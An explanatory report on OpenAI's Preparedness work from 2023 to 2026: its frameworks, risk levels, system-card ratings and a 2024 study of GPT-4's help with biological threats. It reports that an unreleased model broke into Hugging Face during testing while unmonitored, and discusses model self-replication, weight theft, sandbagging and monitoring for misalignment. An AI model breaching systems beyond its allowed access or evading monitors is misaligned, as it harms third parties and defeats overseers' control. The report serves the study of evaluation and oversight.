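# OpenAI's Preparedness publications on dangerous-capability evaluation, 2023 to 2026

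## What the Preparedness team was set up to measure and publish

In October 2023 OpenAI announced a new team called Preparedness to find out whether its most advanced AI models could help cause a catastrophe. OODA Loop's *ChatGPT creator OpenAI builds new team to check AI risks* dates the announcement to 25 October. The announcement, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, named Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as the team's leader and listed four kinds of risk for the team to track: persuasion tailored to individuals; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; and autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and keep running without human help.

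The team also had to write and maintain a policy tying test results to decisions about models. OpenAI published a beta version in December 2023 as the Preparedness Framework, issued a second version in April 2025, and was rewriting the policy again in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The policy deals only with very large harms. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the severe harm or death of many people.

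OpenAI had already reported testing of this kind in the *GPT-4 System Card* in March 2023. Outside experts probed GPT-4's usefulness for weapons and cyberattacks, and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could replicate on its own. Most of the findings described what the experts had got the model to produce, with few scores to compare with a later model's.

OpenAI reassigned Madry in July 2024, The Information reported, and his successor had stepped down by April 2025, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records that OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists. A spokesperson told ETV Bharat, for *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), that research leaders in each risk area now report to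 the company's head of safety. Two questions therefore apply to everything published under the Preparedness name: what it established about the models, and whether it changed as the leaders changed.

### A remit between two other teams

OpenAI already had people working on safety when it set up Preparedness. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) describes a safety team that worked on current products and a Superalignment team that studied future systems more capable than humans. In its update for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI said it planned to give Superalignment 20% of the computing power the company had secured by June 2023.

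In his December talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) placed his own team between Safety Systems and Superalignment. He explained that Safety Systems worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems, Superalignment about bad AIs doing bad things to people, and Preparedness about bad people doing bad things with AI. By these descriptions, Safety Systems and Preparedness had almost the same job, but they worked on different timescales. Safety Systems protected current products from misuse, while Preparedness asked how bad actors' abilities to do things with AI would change from one model to the next, and what protection would have to be ready before the change arrived.

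Preparedness's work also overlapped with Superalignment's. Autonomous replication was on the Preparedness list from the first day, although a model that copies itself and resists shutdown looks like a bad AI. OpenAI gave two reasons for tracking autonomy in the beta framework. Autonomy lets people run misuse at scale that adapts and evades attempts to stop it, and a model would need it to steal its own weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up the model) or to improve itself. Preparedness was therefore to measure whether a model had such abilities, regardless of whether a person or the model itself might use them.

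The beta framework required the team to forecast risks as well as measure them, watch for real misuse, and send a monthly report to OpenAI's leadership, its board and the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews evaluation results. Forecasting mattered because some protections are slow to build. Madry warned that if the company unexpectedly found it had a dangerous model, it might be too late to do anything, and the model would already be worth stealing. He also hoped to publish some version of the monthly reports, with care over what they revealed about capabilities.

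The team also had to look for dangers nobody had listed, which OpenAI called "unknown unknowns". In an early attempt to find them, OpenAI ran a public contest, the Preparedness Challenge, and offered $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best descriptions of an unusual but plausible misuse. It received hundreds of submissions, and the winning ideas included provoking a financial crisis and interfering with a patient's medication. Roughly 70% of entrants stressed that models could make malicious people more persuasive. The team already tracked persuasion as a risk, and OpenAI removed it from the framework in 2025.

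The team's approach reflected Madry's view that discussion of catastrophic risk should move from hypothetical scenarios to measurement, which he presented to a US Senate forum in his *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023). In his talk he added that the reassuring claim that a risk is not real yet needs the firmest support. This standard is hard to meet because a model can fail a test for many reasons other than inability.

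### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has, or gives people, an ability that could lead to severe harm. In computer hacking, for example, a tester can leave a model alone with a vulnerable server and see whether it breaks in, which shows what the model can do. To measure how much the model helps a person, the tester can ask security professionals to hunt for flaws, some with the model and some without. To test the safeguards instead, the tester can take the version that customers will use, with its protections switched on, and try to get it to assist an attack.

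What a model can do alone, how much it can help someone, and whether its safeguards are sufficient are separate questions. A model that cannot finish an attack alone may still save a skilled hacker many hours, and a model that could finish one may reliably refuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the first two questions in its capability thresholds and leaves the third to a separate report. Readers need to know which of these a claim that a model is "safe to release" rests on.

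**Uplift** is how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they already have. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI gave half of its 100 participants the internet and the other half the internet plus GPT-4, then compared their scores on questions about making biological threats. Without such a comparison, a model's answers could seem alarming even if they added nothing to what a search engine would find. The result also depends on the baseline. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI measures help to novices in biology and chemistry against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If the baseline were updated each year to include the latest chatbots, measured uplift could stay small while the absolute level of help kept growing.

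**Elicitation** means bringing out a model's full ability in a test through prompting, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. In the beta framework, OpenAI committed to testing models it had fine-tuned (trained further) for the particular misuse in question. The 2025 version calls for the model's strongest settings and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps), but mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if OpenAI releases the weights. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised this as a quiet reduction in the company's commitments, Obsolete reported.

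Even with thorough elicitation, OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts this but objects that the purpose of testing is to establish an upper bound. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because a model's failure on a test supports a claim of safety only to the extent that the testers tried as hard as a determined attacker would.

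**Pre-mitigation and post-mitigation testing** means running the same tests on a model before and after OpenAI applies safety training and other safeguards. In one of the beta framework's invented examples, a model can buy extra server space before mitigation but fails to do so afterwards. OpenAI wanted both results because the post-mitigation level determines whether it can release the model, while the pre-mitigation level determines how tightly it must guard the model, since a thief who takes the weights may escape OpenAI's controls.

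A **research-only model** answers dangerous questions without refusing, and OpenAI uses it only for testing. In the biological threat study, the biology experts with model access used a research-only version of GPT-4, while the students with access used the standard one. The students lost time trying to get around its safeguards, so their scores reflected the model's refusals as well as its knowledge. Testing with a research-only model keeps refusals from affecting the scores, but the results may overstate what an ordinary customer could obtain.

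An **autograder** is a model that scores answers from another model or a person against a rubric. In the same study, two human experts checked each score before an autograder checked it again. Automated scoring becomes more attractive as releases speed up, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a growing suite of automated tests built to keep pace with them. But an autograder can misread a rubric, and without a human check, its mistakes end up in the result.

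Finally, a **tripwire** is a test whose result should signal a need for caution and further testing. OpenAI designed the biological threat study as one possible tripwire. A clear rise in scores among people with GPT-4 would have been a reason to investigate further, but it would not have proved that anyone could build a weapon. The 2025 framework makes tripwires routine by fixing warning scores for automated tests in advance. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

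### Three forms of publication

OpenAI has published this work as stand-alone studies, open benchmarks and sections of the system cards that accompany its models. These formats differ a good deal in what people outside the company can check.

A stand-alone study examines one question and describes its method at length. The biological threat study is the standard example. OpenAI described how it recruited and divided the participants, what it scored, which statistical tests it ran and where the design was weak, and it offered the data for download. Outsiders can therefore redo the statistics and challenge the design. But OpenAI withheld the full set of tasks and the grading rubrics, saying they could spread dangerous knowledge, and it restricted the research-only model to vetted experts during the experiment. As a result, outsiders cannot judge whether the tasks were the right ones or repeat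 the study exactly.

An open benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, released with enough code or data for others to run it. This form of publication allows the most checking, because outsiders can read the tasks, look for faulty questions and try the benchmark on any model they can reach, including a competitor's. They still cannot reproduce OpenAI's score for an unreleased model, and may struggle to match it for a released one unless they know the settings and tools OpenAI used. Published tasks can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. In April 2025 OpenAI promised to share new benchmarks to support safety work elsewhere. Programming exercises can usually be published without much worry, but OpenAI decided to withhold the biology tasks.

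OpenAI regularly publishes Preparedness results as one part of its system cards, the safety reports that usually accompany a model's release. The *GPT-4o System Card*, from August 2024, combined OpenAI's own Preparedness evaluations with third-party assessments of dangerous capabilities. In the card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under the 2025 framework, OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had found neither model reached "High", the level at which the framework requires safeguards before release, in any of the risk areas it tracks. OpenAI was still publishing system cards in late 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists one for GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released the model to vetted customers that November with a rating of "Critical" in cybersecurity.

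Outsiders can use a system card to compare the published scores with the verdict, and can compare scores across models as long as OpenAI doesn't change the test. If the tasks are private, outsiders have to trust the scores. Even a complete set of scores wouldn't be enough to work out the verdict, because the 2025 framework bases it on "holistic judgment" of all the available evidence. In that framework, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each area and its reasons for releasing a major model, but it may redact or summarise these to protect safety or intellectual property.

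Independent checking could make up for some of this. In the beta framework, OpenAI promised that qualified outside parties would audit the evaluations by reproducing the findings or reviewing the method. Under the more conditional 2025 version, OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible". The company went further in one respect in November 2026, when it began bringing four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) into a secure environment on its premises under *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI describes their task as evaluating its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, so their work is more relevant to whether the protections hold than to whether the published capability scores are right.

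## How test results became risk ratings

Under the beta version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated each model in four areas of risk, and the ratings determined what it could do with the model. Version 2, from April 2025, kept only the top two rating levels and relied more on judgements about safeguards.

### Four categories and four levels

The categories in the beta framework were cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. For each category, OpenAI described what a model could do at four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical.

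Persuasion has the simplest scale. A model rated Low writes material about as convincing as a low-quality article, and one rated Medium matches typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source. A model rated High is as effective as a "country-wide change agent", and one rated Critical can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

In cybersecurity, a Medium model makes skilled attackers much more productive, for instance by more than halving the time they need for key tasks. A High model can find and develop valuable exploits (ways to break in through a software flaw) against well-defended targets without human help. A Critical model can do this across all software, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

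The CBRN rating depends mostly on whom a model can help. At Medium, a model gives experts meaningfully better assistance in making a known threat. At High, it gives that assistance to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, or enables an expert to develop a new threat. At Critical, anyone could make a known threat with its help, or an expert could make a highly dangerous new one. A model is also rated Critical if, once connected to equipment, it could produce a threat without human intervention.

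For autonomy, a model rated Low takes single actions on instruction. A Medium model can chain actions and acquire resources, such as by setting up a cloud server. A High model can do open-ended machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards improving itself. A Critical model can survive and copy itself in the wild at a profit, steal its own weights despite current security, or do AI research with no human involvement.

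A Medium rating in one category has little in common with a Medium rating in another, except that OpenAI responds to both in the same way. Even within cybersecurity, Medium concerns how much the model helps skilled attackers, while High concerns what it can do alone. A test of how much time a model saves professionals is therefore good evidence for a Medium rating but weak evidence for a High one. OpenAI called its definitions of Medium and above "speculative" and said it would refine them.

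### From a score to a rating

The definitions describe real-world abilities, but most tests produce percentages. The beta framework did little to connect the two, and its sample scorecard has X% and Y% in place of scores. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) described the connection a year later. The Preparedness team used certain test results as "indicators" of a possible risk level, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviewed them. If a result met an indicator's threshold or came close, SAG analysed the data further before choosing a rating, so a high score did not determine the rating by itself. OpenAI reported some scores without using them to assess risk, such as o1's results on high-school hacking challenges.

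The chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sent a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or their designee. Leadership then made the decision, which the board could reverse. Leadership also appointed SAG's members and could act without consulting them, because, in OpenAI's words, SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

The beta framework called for two ratings in each category, one before mitigation and one after, and OpenAI attached its two main rules to the second:

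- OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation rating was Medium or below.
- OpenAI could develop a model further only if its post-mitigation rating was High or below.

OpenAI had to strengthen security once a model's pre-mitigation rating reached High. If that rating reached Critical, OpenAI also needed dependable evidence that the model would not begin Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

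These rules applied to forecasts as well as results. In one of the beta framework's hypothetical scenarios, the team finds a better prompting method and projects that a model still in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops training until it has safeguards that would lower the model's post-mitigation rating to High.

A model rated High before mitigation could still reach customers if safeguards lowered its rating to Medium. OpenAI suggested that releasing a model only to trusted parties might be enough. But it also planned to set the post-mitigation rating by repeating the same tests on the safeguarded model, and restricting who can use a model doesn't change its test scores. In version 2, OpenAI abandoned the repeat tests, calling the method "flawed", and chose to assess each safeguard directly.

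### The GPT-4o example

OpenAI published the ratings for GPT-4o on 8 August 2024. Its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) rated the model Low in cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and borderline Medium in persuasion. OpenAI gave the model an overall rating of Medium because the overall rating is the same as the highest category rating.

Some of GPT-4o's results were far from any boundary between risk ratings. On 172 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each, it completed 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It failed all 100 trials of complete autonomous-replication tasks, though it completed some of the steps. In persuasion, by contrast, its text only just crossed a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance, while its voice stayed at Low. OpenAI used the higher of the two results to rate the category.

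Taking the highest of the four ratings makes more sense for catastrophic risks than averaging them, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if it is bad at hacking. An average would also have hidden the one borderline Medium among three Lows. The beta framework had already applied this reasoning to OpenAI's commitments, which took effect when the rating in any one category rose, because abilities don't necessarily improve at the same rate.

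The disadvantage is that the overall rating doesn't show how many categories reached that level, or how narrowly. GPT-4o had a borderline result in one category and was rated Medium overall. Six months later, OpenAI's deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, reached Medium in all four categories and received the same overall rating. Both ratings were low enough to allow release, so the same rules applied to both systems.

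### What version 2 changed for evaluators

The April 2025 version has three Tracked Categories, for which OpenAI sets thresholds and requires tests: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk must meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the AI ability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the ability with tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
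- The harm would be severe, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could bring it about in the same way with the tools available in 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

OpenAI dropped persuasion because it judged that the risk did not meet these criteria. It also split up the autonomy category. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while autonomous replication and long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction) moved to a new list of Research Categories. That list also includes nuclear and radiological threats, sandbagging (performing differently in a test than in real use) and undermining safeguards.

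For Research Categories, OpenAI promises to improve its tests and share summaries of its findings "where feasible", but no test score automatically triggers a restriction. The list of Research Categories is needed partly because of the requirement that a risk be measurable. OpenAI can't sensibly set a threshold for a risk it can't test for, but a danger may be hard to test for because people understand it poorly.

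The three Tracked Categories have only High and Critical thresholds. High now means that a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical means that it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI also changed some of the detailed definitions, making Critical easier to reach in cybersecurity and harder in biology. In cybersecurity, a model can now reach Critical by finding the most serious flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, rather than "across all software projects." In biology, a model that lets anyone make a known threat no longer counts as Critical on those grounds alone. It would still count as High, because it would also help people with basic training.

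The requirements that follow a High finding depend on the category. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI must have strong security controls and protect the model against misuse before releasing it. In cybersecurity, it must do both and also protect against misalignment, where the model itself acts against its developers' intentions, before using the model widely inside the company. For self-improvement, the framework requires only the security controls.

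SAG now receives the evidence in two documents. A **Capabilities Report** contains the automated test results and anything that affects how to interpret them. SAG can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. A **Safeguards Report** lists the ways a particular release could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the risk that remains. If SAG is satisfied, OpenAI can now release a model with High capability even if the safeguards don't lower its score.

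The testing schedule also changed. In the beta framework, OpenAI promised to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute (the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better methods) more than doubled. Version 2 ties testing mainly to releases. It covers a new or updated deployment if the model could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. It also covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI will test a model partway through development if its forecasts justify it. This avoids wasting effort by repeating the same work for every minor update, but OpenAI has to predict which models need testing before it has tested them.

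### The end of the four-level scorecard

OpenAI said it removed the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its Preparedness work. But its o1 system card suggests that Medium was involved. OpenAI reported there that it had strengthened its safeguards, with a focus on CBRN and persuasion, because those risks had recently risen to Medium. The rating influenced where the company put its effort, though it may never have blocked a release.

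Outsiders also lost an early warning. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published on 25 February, reported the company's first Medium rating in cybersecurity. Deep research ran on an early version of o3. Seven weeks later, in the card for the finished o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported only that neither model had reached High in any Tracked Category. Readers now had to work out from the individual test scores, rather than the rating, whether a model was close to the threshold or far below it.

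The table gives each model's highest rating and the categories that received it. For the five models rated under the beta framework, every category not listed was rated Low. The entry for Astra is OpenAI's provisional finding from before the model's release.

| Model | Date of rating | Highest rating | Categories at that rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Medium | Persuasion (borderline) |
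| o1 | December 2024 | Medium | CBRN, persuasion |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Medium | CBRN, persuasion, autonomy |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium | All four |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Medium | CBRN, persuasion |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Below High | All three Tracked Categories |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High | Biology and chemistry |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | High | Biology and chemistry |
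| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity |
| Astra | August 2026 | Possibly Critical | Cybersecurity |

A newer, larger model sometimes received a lower rating than an older, smaller one. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* rated a small reasoning model Medium in autonomy. In the card for GPT-4.5, then the company's largest language model, OpenAI (2025) rated it Low in the same category and noted that it did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most Preparedness tests. OpenAI had trained those three models to reason through problems, whereas GPT-4.5 relied more on its size.

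Mitigation made less difference to the ratings than OpenAI had expected. In the beta framework, the company predicted that ratings would probably fall after mitigation, and its sample scorecard showed persuasion and autonomy dropping from Medium to Low. With o1, SAG left the ratings unchanged after mitigation "to err on the side of caution". GPT-4.5 also remained at Medium in CBRN and persuasion after mitigation.

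### Late and missing system cards

A rating is most useful to the public if it appears when the model does. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it said the model had not scored above Medium in any category, but it did not publish the breakdown by category until almost three months later, when people had already been using the text version for weeks. External testers continued working until late June, and METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities, carried out their assessments after the text version was released.

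The GPT-4o system card focused on the model's new voice features, and it was timely for those because OpenAI was still offering them only in a limited trial. The model's highest Preparedness rating was for text, where the public had only OpenAI's one-line assurance to rely on.

Deep research followed a similar pattern. OpenAI released it to Pro subscribers in February 2025 and published the system card later that month, on the 25th. According to the card, the company had completed Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews before the first launch, then did more human probing and automated testing before widening access. This was a reasonable way to release a new product, and the extra testing counts in OpenAI's favour. But the first customers were using the tool before the public learned that it was the first OpenAI system to reach Medium in cybersecurity.

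OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability. Two months earlier, OpenAI had said the same of GPT-4.5 but still published a full card for it, with ratings in all four categories. Under Version 2, OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments" and decides which releases are major.

Even a system card that appears on time may describe a slightly different model from the one released. OpenAI noted that the o1 it had tested was "near-final" and that the released version's scores might vary. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the newsletter writer thezvi argued that the data did not reflect the model OpenAI released and that the scores were too low to be credible. On college-level hacking challenges, o1 succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 25% for its preview version. OpenAI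 attributed the gap largely to the preview's better instruction-following. If so, the test partly measured instruction-following, which makes it weaker evidence for o1's Low rating in cybersecurity.

### How much the rules leave to judgement

Critics of both versions have objected that the framework depends too heavily on OpenAI's good faith. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a response to the beta, thezvi welcomed the policy and found it better than expected, but called it "very vague" in places and thought its Critical thresholds were too high. He argued that it would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit and did not game the metrics.

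Version 2 is more detailed, but people at OpenAI still make the important judgements. SAG decides whether the framework covers a model in unclear cases, whether the evidence as a whole puts it over a threshold, and whether the safeguards are good enough. Leadership can approve or reject SAG's advice and can accept whatever risk remains.

If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. Under a separate passage, SAG also considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and that passage does not require an announcement. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore influence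 a decision without OpenAI formally lowering its standard.

A good argument for allowing some judgement is that a fixed pass mark, though easy to check, would clear a dangerous model that scored low because its tools broke. Under version 2, SAG can consider the quality of a test when it interprets the score. SAG can also use its judgement to make a rating stricter, as it did when it gave o1 no credit for its mitigations. Within OpenAI, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, a board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. None of these checks lets outsiders tell whether SAG made a judgement out of caution or convenience.

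The LessWrong critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate concern about where OpenAI set its thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity, because cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. If OpenAI set that threshold too high, or misjudged a model's hacking ability, it would also delay the protections against a model acting on its own.

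The same critique pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. For now, version 2 requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the strictest rule in the framework as written, but its effect depends on how demanding a standard OpenAI writes. The company said in version 2 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical.

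### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The two policies can differ in what they cover because the Frontier Governance Framework uses legal thresholds for the computing power behind a model, while the Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently.

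Less than three months later, on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Constantin reports two causes. OpenAI had concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and during testing one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and in its 2023 scenario it had six months' warning, but it announced the rewrite after finding that a model might already be there.

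OpenAI said that most of the framework dated from December 2023, and eWeek reported that the company considered the original obsolete for systems capable of autonomous hacking. Dating the framework to 2023 plays down the changes of 2025, when OpenAI replaced most of the categories, dropped two levels and introduced the two reports. The date is more accurate for the parts that mattered most in Astra's case, because the definition of a Critical cyber capability had changed only slightly since the beta and OpenAI had still left the safeguards for that level to a later version.

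The break-in also showed that better definitions alone would not ensure adequate protections. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. Both versions of the framework base a model's protections on an estimate of its abilities, so an underestimate can leave the model with too little protection.

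OpenAI responded immediately by requiring monitoring, which now applies to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The system checks the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model processes at each step, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. It adds roughly 20% to the computing power required. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, and put its largest training run on hold.

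## The January 2024 study of GPT-4 and biological threats

Weeks after releasing the beta framework, OpenAI published a study, dated 31 January 2024, of whether GPT-4 makes it easier to find out how to create a biological threat. OpenAI believed it was the largest study of its kind so far. Its main finding was that GPT-4 gives people "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, called this "good news, sort of". Critics soon argued that the same data should worry people, and much of the disagreement was about one statistical choice.

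### How the experiment worked

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each cohort, it randomly assigned 25 people to work with the internet alone and 25 to work with the internet and GPT-4. Only the biologists assigned to use GPT-4 received a research-only version of the model.

Biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific, an outside firm, wrote five tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, which OpenAI called ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Every participant attempted all five in a random order, so that practice would not always favour the same task. Because the tasks dealt with different agents and processes, nobody could combine the answers into a plan for a single weapon.

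Participants had to be US citizens or permanent residents, pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. They worked in supervised sessions of up to five hours. The experts worked at a secure site, without their phones, while a proctor watched their screens. The median participant finished in about three hours, and only two of the 100 ran out of time.

OpenAI measured five outcomes:

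- **Accuracy:** whether an answer contained all the key steps.
- **Completeness:** whether it contained the details needed to carry out those steps.
- **Innovation:** whether the participant devised a new approach.
- **Time taken** on each task.
- **Difficulty**, as the participants themselves rated it.

The study scored every measure except time on a scale from 1 to 10. The outside experts who graded accuracy, completeness and innovation did not know who had used GPT-4.

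The accuracy scale gave participants who missed an early step no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it. OpenAI reasoned that an attacker who failed at a basic step could not succeed at the later ones. But Walsh (2024), comparing early studies of AI and biological weapons for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who knew nothing. The rule may therefore have hidden some of the help GPT-4 gave.

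### What GPT-4 changed

Participants with GPT-4 gave more accurate answers on almost every task. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 respectively. OpenAI warned that the gain in completeness might partly arise because a language model produces long, detailed text, while a person searching the web may not write down everything they find.

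GPT-4 made no clear difference to the other three measures. Innovation scores were low in every group, perhaps because participants relied on methods they already knew would work. Participants with and without the model took about 20 to 30 minutes per task and found the tasks about equally hard. Dangerous material was easier to find online than OpenAI had expected. The company concluded that a lack of laboratory access or practical expertise was more likely to stop an attacker than a lack of information.

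The study can't separate two possible reasons experts gained more than students. Experts may be better at asking a model the right questions and spotting its mistakes, but they also had the research-only model. A text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations with GPT-4 and about 1% of the experts'.

The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and the company declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing students with experts. On magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 scored about as well as experts with only the internet. The model may have made up for years of training, or those two tasks may not have depended much on training.

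Several features of the design could have made GPT-4 look less useful than it was. Participants worked alone, whereas some past attackers worked in groups. Using the model was optional, and a few participants with access never used it. OpenAI switched off GPT-4's web browsing and data analysis tools for security reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* called the results "preliminary at best" because of the missing tools.

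Average scores may also be the wrong measure, since an attacker would need an almost entirely correct answer. OpenAI therefore counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A cut-off of 7 gave similar results, and too few people scored 9 or 10 to make those cut-offs useful. OpenAI also counted the tasks on which each expert reached the cut-off. GPT-4 users reached it on more tasks, but the difference, though moderately large, was not significant either.

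### The correction and the footnote

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. To check this, OpenAI used t-tests, which compare the gap between two groups' averages with how much individual scores vary. OpenAI made the tests one-sided, checking only for improvement with GPT-4, which makes a real gain easier to detect.

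OpenAI ran a separate test for each combination of measure, task and cohort, which raised the risk of false positives. With 50 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is about 92%. To reduce this risk, OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. None of the differences was significant at the stricter threshold. OpenAI repeated the analysis with the Mann-Whitney U-test, which compares ranks instead of averages, and got the same result.

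In a footnote, however, OpenAI said that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons. Adding up the five tasks probably also contributed to the change, because it evens out some of the luck in each and so measures more precisely how well a person did.

OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects. Any estimate of how large is rough, because OpenAI did not state how many comparisons it corrected for. Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts would make 50 comparisons.

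The calculation gives the smallest true effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting. It expresses the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person:

*detectable effect = (z for the threshold + z for 80% power) × √(2 ÷ people per arm)*

The z values come from the normal distribution. With 25 people per arm, the square root is 0.283. At a one-sided 5% threshold, the effect is (1.645 + 0.842) × 0.283, or about 0.70 standard deviations. With a correction for 50 comparisons, the threshold falls to 0.1% and the effect is (3.090 + 0.842) × 0.283, or about 1.1. The table adds two intermediate cases, one that corrects only for the five accuracy tests in one cohort and one that corrects for the ten in both.

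| Comparisons corrected for | Threshold for each test | Detectable effect with 25 per arm | People per arm needed to detect half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.70 | 50 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.90 | 81 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.97 | 94 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1.11 | 124 |

Even an effect of 0.70 standard deviations is large. It would put the average GPT-4 user ahead of about 76% of the people who had only the internet. If GPT-4 helped that much on a task, a test corrected for 50 comparisons would miss the effect about 73% of the time.

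### The dispute over "at most a mild uplift"

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued in February 2024 that OpenAI should not have used the Bonferroni correction. In his view, the correction is for researchers who search through many unrelated possibilities and report whichever one stands out, while OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether a language model makes people more accurate. He thought the company had underreported the risk, probably by accident, and should have used a simple test of overall accuracy.

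Marcus was right that the Bonferroni correction was too strict for this question. It is strictest when tests overlap, as they did here, because the same people did all five tasks and a good answer tends to score well on both accuracy and completeness. But OpenAI listed five outcomes without naming a main one, so it would also be wrong to choose total accuracy as the deciding test after seeing that it was the one that passed. Marcus's remedy, a single preregistered test with a larger group of experts and no correction, would avoid this problem.

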